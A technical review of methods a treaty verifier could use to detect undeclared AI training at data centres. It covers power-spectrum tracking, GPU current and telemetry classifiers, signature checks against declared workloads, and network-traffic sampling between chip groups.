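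With 23 choices in each of 36 frames, there are about 10^49 possible paths. The Viterbi algorithm, which gives the tracker its name, finds the exact best path without checking them all. It works through the frames in order and keeps only the best path to each bin, because a worse path to the same bin can never overtake it. This takes fewer than 20,000 comparisons.

The verifier raises an alarm when V exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set at about 0.91 so that 1% of the honest site's five-minute windows would exceed it. In their example of inference alone, the best path scored 0.73.

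### Results against an operator who doesn't hide

The researchers scored 200 simulated windows of training at each level of drift. The tracker detected all of them when the cadence drifted by up to 0.4 Hz (one standard deviation), 99% at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz. A fixed-frequency test called a matched filter, which looks for the highest peak in the spectrum, detected 98% of windows without drift, but only 59% at 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz. Another standard test, which needs the cycles to stay in step for the whole five minutes, never detected more than 3%, because the 10% variation between iterations puts them out of step even without drift.

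The lower drift levels matter most in practice. A fault that slowed a 1 Hz run by 10–40% would lower its cadence by 0.1 to 0.4 Hz, the range where the matched filter fails. A drift of 1.5 Hz is larger than most of the cadences, so it is a stress test rather than something expected in an ordinary run.

To see how much better any method could do, the researchers built a near-optimal test that uses the average spectra of both training and inference. It caught every window, and the tracker was within four percentage points of it throughout. A real verifier wouldn't have those spectra, but the tracker doesn't need them, since it assumes only that there is a line and that it moves slowly.

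The 1% false-alarm rate is less certain than the detection rates. It allows 2 of 200 honest windows to exceed the threshold, and with so few windows the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 3.6%. Even at exactly 1%, an honest site would set off about three alarms a day, since a day has 288 five-minute windows, so a verifier would have to combine many windows before accusing anyone. The threshold also comes from simulated inference. At a real site, the verifier would need recordings known to contain no hidden training, and calibrating heat sensors poses the same difficulty. The researchers suggest instead using artificial records derived from the site's own measurements.

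### The meter it needs

This method works with an inaccurate meter as long as the meter is fast, which is a large advantage over comparing total energy. A meter that reads 5% too high raises the signal at every frequency by the same factor, so dividing by the median removes the error. Random meter noise also matters little, because in the simulation it was about 10,000 times weaker than the fluctuations from inference.

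| Condition | Detection holds | Detection fails or weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Readings per second | 2 or more: near 100% | 1: 33% |
| Averaging time per reading | 0.5 seconds: 94% | 1 second: 32% |
| Damping between chips and meter | Half the swing removed: at most 2 points lost | 90–100% removed at 1.0–1.2 Hz: 45–63% |

Slow sampling fails because a verifier needs at least two readings per cycle to identify the frequency of a cadence. With one reading a second, a cadence of 0.9 Hz looks like an oscillation of 0.1 Hz, which lies outside the search range. With two readings a second, a cadence of 1.2 Hz appears at 0.8 Hz, where the tracker can still find it. The tracker can find it there only because the simulated meter doesn't filter out fast variations before sampling. Many real meters do, and a meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second.

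Averaging removes the rhythm in another way. If each reading is the mean over τ seconds, an oscillation of frequency f keeps only this fraction of its swing:

sin(π × f × τ) ÷ (π × f × τ)

When power swings at 1 Hz, averaging each reading over half a second leaves 64% of the swing, while averaging over a full second removes it entirely because each reading then covers exactly one high phase and one low phase.

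Billing meters typically total energy over 15 or 30 minutes. A 15-minute total covers 900 complete cycles of a 1 Hz cadence, so no trace of the cadence remains. Many data-center instruments are also too slow. Engineers who metered a cluster for a ranking of efficient supercomputers got one reading a second. At Meta, according to Ardestani and colleagues, the power supplies in the racks measure every 100 milliseconds, which is fast enough, but they average over one second and log a value only every few seconds.

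The meter's position also matters because, as Mughees and colleagues note, storage in the racks, battery systems and other equipment can weaken fluctuations before they reach the grid connection. The simulation assumes that the swing passes through unchanged. Even an honest operator may smooth it on purpose, because large swings can damage equipment and disturb the grid. Ardestani and colleagues describe software at Meta that fills the dips in power with extra computation, and they report that it removed the training pulses while reducing performance by less than 3%. An honest site that runs such software might not show a detectable line. If the smoothing comes from a battery, the verifier can put a meter between the battery and the chips, but that doesn't help with software that changes the chips' own power draw.

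### Innocent loads with the same rhythm

A line in the spectrum shows only that something in the building repeats at a regular interval. To find out what besides training would set off an alarm, the researchers simulated seven loads without any background jobs. They scored each load with three decision rules, which combined the tracker's result with other features or used the shape of the power record.

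| Simulated load | Trains a model? | Scored as training |
|---|---|---|
| Training that discards its weight updates | No | 100% |
| Calculation of updates without applying them | No | 97–100% |
| Repeating program unrelated to AI | No | 100% |
| Power controller cycling at 0.4 Hz | No | 100% |
| Inference with requests in waves at 0.9 Hz | No | 100% |
| Training that shares the meter with unrelated work | Yes | 100% |
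| Asynchronous training with an unsteady cadence | Yes | 47–100% |

The researchers made several of the innocent loads by slightly altering their training model, so the high scores are unsurprising. The scores don't measure how often real sites run such loads. The job in the first row performs all the steps of training and then discards the result, so it draws power in the same pattern as real training. Any method that relies on the power record alone must flag both equally often, whatever the sampling rate.

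**Power controllers.** On a single A100, the researchers measured an oscillation between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz that came from the card's power management. It appeared whenever the load varied, but not when the card was idle or under a constant load. The oscillation should matter less at a large site, because the controllers on different cards run independently and their oscillations partly cancel.

**Batch and periodic inference.** Some inference is more regular than the simulation assumes. When an operator processes a large file of prompts overnight, or dedicates a group of servers to reading prompts, the chips may repeat similar steps in unison. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a repeating power pattern on real GPUs that were kept running a fixed number of requests, with each request replaced as it finished. Requests that started together tended to finish together,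 so power rose and fell with a period close to the average time per request.

Whether that period falls in the search range depends mainly on the length of the answers. Assuming each token takes 10 milliseconds, answers of 128 tokens finish in about 1.3 seconds, or 0.78 Hz, which could look like training. Answers of 2,048 tokens take about 20 seconds, which is far too slow to be confused with training. Requests from ordinary users vary in length and arrive irregularly, which should blur the pattern. A service that classifies short texts in bulk would be a more likely source of false alarms.

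An agreement may allow fine-tuning or small training runs, which have the same kind of rhythm as forbidden training. The threshold in the simulation already allows for eight small jobs that together use a tenth of the peak power. If the operator is allowed to use a third of the site for fine-tuning, the tracker will probably detect the line it produces. The verifier can't tell from the line whether the job is permitted or forbidden, or how much computation it performed. For that, the researchers rely on total energy, which gives only wide bounds.

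One remedy is to keep a list of known spectral lines for each site, as physicists do for interference in gravitational-wave detectors. The verifier would need access to the building to compile the list, and an operator who knew it could time training steps to match a listed line. The verifier could also require operators to declare batch inference and fine-tuning in advance and to explain any line that appears outside the declared hours.

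### How well the simulation matches real power

All the detection rates depend on simulated training and inference. Ko and Zhu report that their model of training agrees qualitatively with public power records and what data-center engineers have seen. They couldn't test it numerically, because operators keep facility-scale measurements secret.

Measurements from smaller systems support the basic idea. Vercellino and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 2 to 16 servers and found power fluctuations consistent with GPUs computing and communicating in step. The standard deviation of total power grew in proportion to the number of servers, as expected if their power rises and falls together. Going from 2 to 16 servers therefore increased it about 8 times, whereas independent fluctuations would have increased it only about 2.8 times. However, the standard deviation covers whole runs, including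 start-up and pauses, so it doesn't measure the training rhythm alone. Wang and colleagues also found a regular power cycle in their fine-tuning runs, with longer dips whenever the software saved a copy of the model. The cycles were shorter and more regular on the H100 and H200 than on older GPUs.

The sources differ on the shape of the cycle. *EasyRider* (2026) reports a drop of 80–95% of a large cluster's load, compared with Ko and Zhu's 30%. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes the communication phase as a short spike in power instead of a dip. The tracker relies only on repetition, so it should work in either case, and a deeper drop would make the line easier to find.

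Disagreement about the frequency is more serious. *EasyRider* places the drops every few seconds, and a cycle of four seconds has a frequency of 0.25 Hz, just below the search range. A rough calculation for a large run gives an even slower rhythm. Mughees and colleagues mention Llama 3 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters that Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token. With an assumed 16 million tokens per iteration and 40% utilisation, one iteration takes

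(6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.6 × 10^7) ÷ (16,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 6 seconds,

or 0.16 Hz. Communication within the iteration may add faster rhythms. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes fluctuations of 5 to 30 Hz inside the slower cycle, and Mughees and colleagues give 20 to 40 Hz for communication. These are too fast for the simulated search. The verifier can extend the search to lower frequencies by using longer frames, but each five-minute window then contains fewer of them. Nobody has shown how well the tracker would perform there, and the largest runs are the ones that a treaty would most want to catch.

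The inference model has weaker support, because the researchers chose its fluctuations themselves and did not compare it with measurements. Published recordings suggest that it is roughly right for ordinary user traffic. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) found that GPU power closely follows the number of active requests and jumps when new prompts arrive, which fits the model's irregular bursts. The simulation also treats the site's inference as a single service. A real site would run many copies, and if they were independent, their fluctuations would partly cancel, making a training line easier to see. But Vercellino and colleagues recorded sudden drops in power even under a steady stream of requests, which the model does not include. The repeating pattern that Wang and colleagues found also contradicts the model for some kinds of batch work.

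Their data could provide a first check. It contains 405 inference runs and 1,788 fine-tuning runs with ten readings a second, which is fast enough for the tracker. However, the inference readings are smoothed averages that hide some sub-second peaks, and all the data comes from sensors on a few GPUs at a time, not from a meter outside a building. A single GPU is an especially poor substitute for a cluster because it never waits for other GPUs. On one A100 drawing about 370 watts, Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that the cadence changed the draw by only a few watts. They planned to measure real training on many GPUs with an external meter, but did not yet have the equipment.

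## Does it look like training, or like the declared work?

A verifier can't tell what caused a regular rhythm in a power record from the rhythm alone, so it has to compare the record with something. A classifier compares it with examples of training and other work, and reports which kind it most resembles. A signature check compares it with recordings of the work the operator declared, and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. Three studies from 2026 tried these approaches on real GPUs, but took measurements at the chip or its supply cable instead of at the building's supply cable.

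### Two comparisons

Scher and Thiergart described both approaches in 2024 and expected a plain classifier to do badly against a government that was trying to cheat. By default, the verifier would train the classifier on work it ran on its own chips. The monitored country might use different models, software or even its own chip designs, so its measurements could look unlike anything in the verifier's data. The country could also slow hidden training down to resemble inference. If training typically used 40% of a chip's capacity and inference 20%, this would take twice the time or twice the chips.

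A signature check uses recordings from the operator's own hardware, each covering a specific workload that an inspector has confirmed, such as a certain 70-billion-parameter model on 128 H100s. Hidden training would have to resemble one particular service, which is harder than just not resembling training. The inspector doesn't need to see sensitive prompts, because a model should behave much the same electrically whether it answers questions about sport or cybersecurity.

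Scher and Thiergart left most of the practical questions open. They didn't know how stable the signatures were, which measurements to use, or how finely to define a workload, since the same model might need one recording for 16 chips and another for 128. They also didn't settle whether permitted and forbidden work would differ enough to tell apart, how often inspectors could investigate alarms, or how an inspector could be sure that the code on the screen was the code on the chips.

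Baker and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the verifier records permitted work on its own hardware. Those recordings would still have to be valid for the operator's chips, so part of the original problem remains.

### Classifying the current in a supply cable

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested a classifier on one H200. They clamped a Rogowski probe, a coil that senses the magnetic field of a changing current, around the card's power cable and took about 10 million readings a second. The probe captures fluctuations in the GPU's current but not the total, because it doesn't respond to steady current.

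They made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 open language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU. Each language model ran inference and three forms of training: updating all the weights, updating only a small set of added weights (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA), and combining several batches of data before each update.

The classifier is a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees. Its first stage separates AI work from everything else, and its second separates training from inference. It uses 30 features of each recording, such as the share of the signal in each frequency band, and none of them depends on the size of the current. When Gargiulo and Kulp tested it on language models that were not among its examples, it classified 97% of the recordings correctly. Always answering "training" would have been correct 55% of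 the time.

The classifier works because a training step has phases that inference lacks. In the forward pass, the model processes data as it does in inference. The backward pass then calculates how each weight should change, and the optimizer update changes the weights. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the arithmetic circuits have less to do and the current briefly drops. The phases differ most clearly at frequencies below 200 Hz, and almost all of the signal lies below 20,000 Hz. Gargiulo and Kulp could therefore discard most of their readings and still get about 95% accuracy with 38,000 a second, which suggests that a verifier could use a much slower instrument.

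It is unclear how far the 97% carries over to a real service. The inference recordings cover only prefill, the stage in which a model reads its prompt. Prefill is hard to distinguish from training because both perform the same forward pass, but generating text loads a GPU quite differently. Every training recording also contained at least one complete optimizer update. By the rough estimate for Llama 3 405B, one training iteration takes about six seconds, so a five-second recording might miss the update.

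### Classifying the chip's own readings

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already report through software, including power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and traffic between the GPU and the rest of the server. Taking each reading once a second was enough. That is slow compared with the cable probe, but the classifier could combine all nine readings.

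The study covers 1,404 runs, or about 117 GPU-hours, on nine types of GPU, from a laptop card to the B200. Some runs used all eight GPUs in a server. There were 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 runs of other work such as cryptocurrency mining, video processing and scientific simulation. The inference runs included models of more than 600 billion parameters, which the recordings from the H200 cable did not.

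Rahman and Tajdari calculated 166 features from each 30-second window of readings and used a random forest to classify the window as training or not. It was correct for 98.2% of windows on average. That average includes 421 training runs that the researchers had disguised, and the classifier's examples often contained related disguises. A classifier fitted only to undisguised work averaged 97.6% on ordinary workloads that were not among its examples.

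The false positive rate, measured over windows that contained no training, was 3.06%. A GPU doing permitted work all day produces 2,880 half-minute windows, so at that rate about 88 of them would look like training. The errors may be concentrated in a few kinds of work, in which case some operators would see far more false alarms than others.

Scher and Thiergart worried that a classifier wouldn't carry over to unfamiliar chips. Rahman and Tajdari tested this with undisguised work on nine GPU types, leaving out each type in turn and fitting the classifier to the other eight. It made no errors on eight of the left-out types and was right more than 99% of the time on the B200. Classifiers fitted to a single type did much worse, and those fitted to one consumer card often scored below 50% on data-center GPUs. So a verifier may not need examples from the operator's exact chip if it has examples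 from enough other types. But all nine types came from NVIDIA, and the programs used standard software.

The classifier needs to know how the readings change over time, as well as how much arithmetic a program does for each byte it fetches from memory. Training does a lot of arithmetic per byte, so that ratio alone would be a simpler test, but Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of inference and similar work on an H100, and 101 fell within the range for training. Prefill in 32-bit numbers matched training almost exactly.

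They also point to energy use. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training should use about three times as much energy per token as inference. The researchers expect energy to become more important as operators get better at hiding other features. However, the verifier would need to know how many tokens the chip processed, and would usually have only the declared number.

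### Who controls the readings

Both classifiers missed a good part of the best-disguised training. Telemetry also has a more basic weakness, because it passes through the operator's software. An operator could record a GPU's telemetry during permitted inference and send that recording to the verifier while the GPU trains a model. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that improving the classifier would not help, because the recorded readings come from actual inference.

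Rahman and Tajdari accept this and say the chip would need to protect its counters from tampering and sign the readings with a key held in hardware, using a nonce so that nobody can pass off old readings as new. The chip would also have to prove that nobody had modified the monitoring software. Chips don't yet offer all of this for activity readings. For now, the 98.2% is more relevant to a cloud company that wants to know what its customers are running, because a customer controls the programs on a rented GPU but not the system that reads the GPU's counters.

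If nobody interferes, the GPU's power readings follow real power use fairly well. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a smart plug that measured its power draw once a second. Across 13 undisguised workloads, wall power rose by 0.97 watts for each extra watt the GPU reported, with scatter of about 38 watts around the fitted line.

A probe that belongs to the verifier doesn't rely on the operator's software. To defeat it, the operator has to change what the GPU does, which usually slows the training. But someone has to install the probe and make sure the operator doesn't move it or tamper with its output. Gargiulo and Kulp think this would probably require a continuous presence on site.

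### A check that learns only the declared work

Tom Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* appears to report the first experiment on a signature check that uses measurements from outside the chip. The setup is again an H200 with a Rogowski probe, this time taking about 200,000 readings a second. The 62 runs contain 23.4 hours of current recordings, long enough to test the check as a continuous monitor, whereas Gargiulo and Kulp's five-second recordings each show only one workload.

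The declared work consisted of prefill, decode (text generation) and idling. Every AI workload used the same small language model, with 168 million parameters. Kimpson hid the training in five ways: alternating it with inference, running it beside inference on the same GPU, varying the timing of its steps, padding the steps, and lowering the GPU's power limit.

The check divides the current into five-second windows and calculates 25 features for each, adapted from those of Gargiulo and Kulp. It then scores each window with an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the windows at random values of random features until each window is on its own. An unusual window takes few splits to isolate, so it gets a high score. Kimpson fitted the forest only to declared work, using 680 windows that total just under an hour.

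Kimpson then used a separate set of 340 windows, half decode and half idle, to set the threshold at 0.629, the score that 5% of them exceeded. These windows and the ones used to fit the model make up the reference recording. When the check runs as a monitor, it scores a new window every second and starts an alarm if three out of five consecutive windows score above the threshold.

The check flagged every window in which training ran beside inference, and at least 99.9% of windows for each of the other disguises. Kimpson measured these rates on recordings from the development stage, so the test wasn't fully independent, although the model wasn't fitted to any of the training workloads.

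On a separate test day, 192 bursts of training, each lasting between 5.1 seconds and 4 minutes, alternated with declared inference. The recording cut four short, and the monitor detected all of the other 188. Kimpson counted 47 of these as detected because an alarm was already active when the training began. For the other 141, the median delay was 3.0 seconds. Setting the threshold so that anywhere from 1% to 10% of the threshold windows exceeded it did not change the number of detections.

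The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but nearly all of that time was idle. The test day included only 28 minutes of decode without hidden training, and no declared prefill. The monitor raised no alarms during those 28 minutes, but the true false-alarm rate during decode could be as high as 6.3 an hour (the upper 95% limit).

The scores for permitted and hidden work were also close. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while hidden training, open training and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The overlap came entirely from the first window of each decode run. The hardest case to detect, a run in which training and inference shared the GPU with no limit on either, scored as low as 0.658. When Kimpson resampled the runs used to set the threshold, it rose as high as 0.641.

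Part of that uncertainty may come from the equipment. The digitiser didn't filter out fast variations before sampling, so they could appear as false lower-frequency signals. When the GPU was idle, these false signals could have been up to 13 times as strong as the real one. Idle windows help set the threshold, so a different digitiser might have led to a different threshold.

### What an alarm means

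An alarm from the signature check means that the work doesn't match the declaration, not that the GPU was training. When the GPU ran undeclared non-AI programs, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. It also flagged every window of a run that performed all the steps of training and then discarded the results. If an agreement requires operators to declare everything, such alarms are correct, and the verifier has good reason to ask what was running. If it bans only large-scale training, many alarms could come from harmless work.

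For comparison, Kimpson fitted a classifier of Gargiulo and Kulp's design to recordings from the same GPU, including some labelled as training. It also caught all 188 bursts, with no false alarms during the non-AI programs and three in the 28 minutes of decode. These conditions were close to ideal for a classifier, because it was fitted to recordings of the operator's own card doing the declared work.

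Classifiers fitted to other recordings were less reliable. Kimpson fitted two versions to Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings. One, whose examples included disguised training, labelled every window of the declared prefill as training. The other, fitted without those examples, labelled only 2.4% of prefill that way but missed the hardest hidden run completely. This looks like the transfer problem that Scher and Thiergart expected, even though both sets of recordings came from the same model of GPU. Differences in sampling and filtering may explain some of it.

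### Loud and silent failures

If the operator honestly declares decode, prefill and idling, but the inspectors record only decode, the check flags the other two as suspicious. When Kimpson tried this, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. Kimpson calls this a loud failure because the monitor is useless, but the verifier can at least see that something is wrong.

With a small change, the same mistake stops the monitor from raising any alarms. Kimpson again fitted the model only to decode windows but set the threshold using both decode and idle windows. The model had never seen an idle GPU, so the idle windows scored high. Because the threshold is set so that only 5% of these windows exceed it, it rose from 0.569 to 0.786, which was also above the scores of the hidden training. The monitor missed all 188 bursts and raised no alarms on declared work.

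| Work used to fit the model | Work used to set the threshold | Threshold | Training beside inference: windows flagged | Bursts of hidden training | Declared work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | 0.629 | 100% | All 188 caught | One false alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Decode | Decode | 0.569 | 100% | 164 of 188 began with an alarm already on | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
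| Decode | Decode, idle | 0.786 | 0% | All 188 missed | No alarms |

Both faulty versions left prefill out of the model. With the lower threshold, the check flagged all prefill, which would have alerted the verifier. With the higher threshold, it flagged none, so another gap in the reference hid the missing prefill.

An operator could also cause a silent failure on purpose by training a model while the inspectors record the threshold windows. The threshold is the score that 5% of these windows exceed, so it jumps once training makes up about 5% of them. Adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 340 threshold windows reduced detection of the hardest hidden run to zero.

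Contaminating the windows used to fit the model had less uniform effects. With 50 windows of training added to the 680, the check missed all of a separate run that updated all the weights, but it still flagged all LoRA training. The hardest run to hide required about 1,000 windows of training. These were exploratory tests with training taken from Kimpson's own recordings. An operator who could choose what to run during the inspection might need fewer windows.

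### Testing a monitor that stays quiet

Neither the working monitor nor the blind one raised an alarm during declared decode, so a verifier can't tell them apart by waiting. Months without an alarm might mean that the operator is honest or that the check would never detect anything.

The verifier can test the monitor by running known training on the monitored GPU and checking whether the monitor flags it. The working version flagged 100% of ordinary, undisguised training, and the blind version, with its threshold of 0.786, flagged 0.17%. But this test would not have exposed the 90 seconds of contamination. The contaminated version still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training while missing the hardest hidden run, because ordinary training looks much less like the declared work than that run does.

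The test runs therefore have to resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden training the verifier fears would. This makes the method less appealing, because the verifier can fit the check without examples of disguised training but needs them to test it. The verifier should also run the monitor on separate recordings of each declared workload, to find any workloads that the reference leaves out.

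Preventing contamination requires making recordings while the operator can't train. Kimpson's recordings could be trusted because the experimenter made them. An inspector in someone else's data center would need another guarantee, and Scher and Thiergart had already found it hard to see how an inspector could confirm what code was running. Kimpson compares the problem to nuclear warhead verification, where inspectors can check a warhead against a template but first have to establish that the template is genuine.

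The inspectors also have to come back on several days. Kimpson fitted small references to ten windows from about four minutes of a single decode run. On average, these references wrongly flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days and 11% of the rest of their own run. Some of the errors therefore came from the short recording, and the rest presumably came from differences between days. This experiment used a different flagging rule from the main check, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with the main check's false alarm rate.

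The full reference included decode from three different days and was much more stable. Across all five decode runs, it flagged 5 of 850 windows, each the first in its run. Idle recordings varied more, with 9% flagged on one day and 0.1% on the day before. All the decode recordings were made within five days, so they provide little evidence of how a signature would hold up over a year of software updates and aging hardware.

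### More models, more chips

Kimpson's results partly answer the question of how finely to define workloads. When the reference left out prefill, the check flagged all the prefill, even though it came from the same language model as the decode. Prefill keeps the arithmetic circuits busy, while decode spends more of its time waiting for memory. The verifier has to record both, but a single isolation forest can learn to accept both.

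A commercial service would have a much longer list. It might run dozens of models with different prompt lengths and numbers of users, and change its software every few weeks. Kimpson didn't test how much more recording this would require. Each addition could also broaden the definition of normal work and make it easier for hidden training to pass as normal, and the margin was already thin with one model.

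That model is about 2,400 times smaller than Llama 3 405B, which also affects the timing. Kimpson counted a window as training only if it contained at least one complete step. If a large run takes six seconds per step, no five-second window would qualify, so the verifier would have to use longer windows and remeasure the detection rates.

Kimpson also fixed the disguises in advance, whereas a determined operator would adjust them to get past the check. The experiment left out the kind of disguise that had most often fooled the two classifiers, and it didn't test a single probe on the power supply of several GPUs. Scher and Thiergart were considering clusters of many chips, with signatures that combined power draw with the traffic between chips.

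## Comparing network traffic with declared work

In a simple layout, a tap on the cables between groups of chips would record thousands of times more data during training than during inference. More complicated layouts narrow the gap, and training methods that rarely synchronise could almost close it.

### Traffic inside the cluster and at its edge

Cankaya's research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (last updated April 2026) distinguishes traffic that crosses the edge of the data center from traffic that stays inside. Users' requests, the model's answers and administrators' commands cross the edge. Inside, one network usually connects the chips to each other and another connects them to storage, though some operators combine the two.

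During training, most of the traffic between copies of the model consists of gradients, the numbers that determine how each weight should change. Chips that hold different parts of one copy also send each other activations, the intermediate results of the calculation. The storage network carries training data to the chips and saved weights back. Very little traffic has to cross the network's edge if the operator loaded the data beforehand.

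Inference also produces activations, but no gradients. The storage network is busy mainly when a server loads a model. Requests and answers cross the network edge all day.

Suppose the example facility's 16,000 H100s train a model with 70 billion parameters, and each copy of it occupies 128 chips. That makes 125 copies. At 16 bits per gradient, one copy's gradients take up 140 gigabytes (GB), and after every step the copies have to add theirs together. A common method is the ring all-reduce. Each copy cuts its gradients into 125 pieces and passes them piece by piece to its neighbor, which adds its own values and passes on the sums. The finished sums then travel around the ring again. With n copies, each one sends

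2 × (n − 1) ÷ n × 140 GB

per step, which is 278 GB for 125 copies and approaches 280 GB for larger numbers. With the batch size and utilisation assumed earlier for Llama 3 405B, a step takes about 1.05 seconds, so each copy sends roughly 265 GB a second.

If the same chips each run inference at 1,000 tokens a second, the facility produces 64 megabytes (MB) of text a second, at 4 bytes per token. Actual traffic is larger because many services send each token in a separate message, which Cankaya estimates at about 250 bytes.

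| Tap position | Synchronised training | Text inference |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of one 128-chip group | 265 GB/s going out | 0.5 MB/s of bare text, or 32 MB/s as messages |
| Edge of the data center | About 61 MB/s of training text coming in, unless already stored | 64 MB/s of bare text going out, or 4 GB/s as messages |

Training produces about 8,000 times as much traffic between groups as inference does, even counting the message format. Traffic volume at the edge of the building doesn't usefully distinguish the two, and an operator with stored training data could leave the outside link almost idle. A verifier who wants to judge by volume therefore has to tap the links between groups.

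### Layouts that blur the contrast

The factor of 8,000 assumes that a whole model fits inside one group. If the operator splits the model's layers between two groups, the activations for every token have to pass from one group to the other. If each token's activations are 8,192 2-byte numbers, 256 chips generating 1,000 tokens a second per chip would send 4.2 GB a second between the groups. Training would then produce only about 60 times as much traffic as inference.

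Large services also divide inference into stages. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, read prompts on units of 4 servers and generated text on units of 18 servers (144 GPUs), according to figures quoted by Cankaya. The units that read prompts must send their stored intermediate results, known as the key-value cache, to the units that generate text. If the cache takes 0.3 MB per token and a chip reads 5,000 prompt tokens a second, that chip sends 1.5 GB a second. This is close to the 2.1 GB a second of gradient traffic per chip in the training example.

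The verifier can avoid some of this confusion by requiring operators to keep both stages of inference in the same group. Timing and direction also help, since caches move one way whenever a prompt has been processed, while gradients move both ways after every training step. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the scores its answers receive, is harder to classify because many of the chips run ordinary inference between deliveries of new weights.

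### Counting bytes against the declaration

If an operator declares only inference within groups, the verifier can predict little traffic between them, and gradient traffic from hidden training would far exceed that prediction. This comparison does not require a precise estimate of utilisation or energy per operation.

Traffic is less informative when the operator declares training. The verifier predicts the total by multiplying the number of steps by the gradient traffic per step, so it can check the model's size and the length of the run. But gradient traffic doesn't depend on how much text the model processes in each step, so an operator can double the batch size, and with it the arithmetic, without sending more gradients. Sending gradients as 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers would also halve the traffic.

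One researcher tried to estimate the number of training operations from power, memory use and traffic together, using a workstation with two NVIDIA V100s. The V100 is a data-center GPU two generations older than the H100. Each GPU held a complete copy of a small language model, and the two exchanged gradients after every step over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. The estimator used the formula

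operations = (E − a × memory traffic − b × link traffic − P × t) ÷ e

where E is the energy above idle, t is the running time and P is a fixed overhead in watts. The constants a and b are the energy per terabyte moved, and e is the energy per operation. The researcher fitted all four constants to runs whose true operation count was known from the sizes of the matrices.

The data covered 88 combinations of model shape, text length, batch size and optimizer, with ten runs of each. All of them kept both GPUs at least 80% busy. In each of 200 trials, the researcher calibrated the formula on a random two-thirds of the combinations and tested it on the rest. The median error was 15.1%. Leaving out link traffic didn't change that figure, and using power alone reduced it to 12.9%. A small neural network with inputs from all three sources reached 10.4%.

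The experiment was too limited to support the researcher's conclusion that power meters might be enough for this purpose and that network taps might be unnecessary. The formula used traffic only to subtract the energy of moving data, so it didn't test whether traffic can reveal a hidden job. The experiment used just two GPUs, both always training, so there was no inference to distinguish from training. All the readings came from the chips' own telemetry.

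Even a median error of 10.4% is large for enforcing a cap. If the errors were normally distributed, it would correspond to a standard error of about 15%. With false-alarm and miss rates of 5% each, the detection limit would be around half of the declared operations. A verifier who had measured the declared job itself should do better.

The researcher then took the operator's role and tried to mislead the estimator in five ways, each limited to at most doubling the GPU time. Pausing the job made the monitor record one run as four, though the four could still be added up to get a total. Slowing the steps didn't prevent detection. Unusual model shapes and batch sizes pushed the error outside its normal range, but capping the GPUs' power did not. The strongest approach raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst case the estimate was 41% too low. The neural network was the most accurate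 on ordinary jobs but also the easiest to mislead. The researcher designed both the estimator and the attacks, and did not check whether the altered jobs would still train a useful model.

### Limiting bandwidth between groups

A verifier can also require a network that is too slow for ordinary large-scale training. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group and slow connections to everything outside it. The operator would use special networking equipment, and inspections and camera footage would confirm that nobody had added cables. This approach needs no new chips and no access to the operator's code, so Scher and Thiergart consider it one of the most effective options if countries need verification soon.

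Suppose the limit is 1 gigabit (125 MB) a second for each group in the example. Text inference needs 32 MB a second, well within the limit. Sending 278 GB of gradients would take 37 minutes, while the computation takes about a second, so synchronised training would be some 2,000 times slower. Loading a new 70-billion-parameter model would take about 19 minutes, which most services could tolerate.

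The limit would restrict other permitted work more. In Cankaya's tests on H100s, a fast image generator produced about 300 times as much data per GPU-hour as a language model. A 128-chip group running that generator would produce roughly 150 MB a second, which is over the limit. Scher and Thiergart expect the same problem with video and warn that a change in how developers build AI systems could make any fixed limit obsolete. DeepSeek's 144-GPU units wouldn't fit in a 128-chip group.

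The limit also does not restrict training inside a group. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s perform about 4 × 10^23 operations in 90 days and would need more than six years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. But manufacturers are connecting more and faster chips together. Google's largest groups have over 9,000 of its own AI chips (TPUs). At the H100 speed used here, 9,000 chips would perform 2.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. Cankaya thinks a single rack of NVIDIA's planned NVL576 system could train what now counts as a frontier model. A limit based on the number of chips would therefore have to fall as chips get faster.

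### Sampling the links between groups

If an operator needs fast links between groups, the verifier can record samples of the traffic. Cankaya considers a 256-GPU unit whose links to other units have a combined capacity of 204.8 terabits a second. Storing all that traffic would be infeasible, so he suggests putting a passive splitter on every optical fiber to divert 5–10% of the light. An optical switch then connects one randomly chosen fiber at a time to a recorder. Recording 0.01% of the capacity would produce about 20 gigabits of data a second, and the equipment would cost around $25,000, or 0.2% of the price of the unit.

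The operator can't predict which fiber the recorder will sample next. Each sample's label gives its job, layer and training step, and the verifier re-runs that part of the declared work to check whether it produces the same numbers. If 0.1% of the samples came from undeclared work, 3,000 random samples would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

Checking even a small sample of traffic can require the verifier to repeat a whole training step, because a piece captured during a ring all-reduce may already combine the gradients from all 125 copies of the model. Repeating one step takes 16,000 chips for 1.05 seconds, or 4.7 chip-hours. Repeating 3,000 steps would take about 14,000 chip-hours, or less than an hour of the facility's time.

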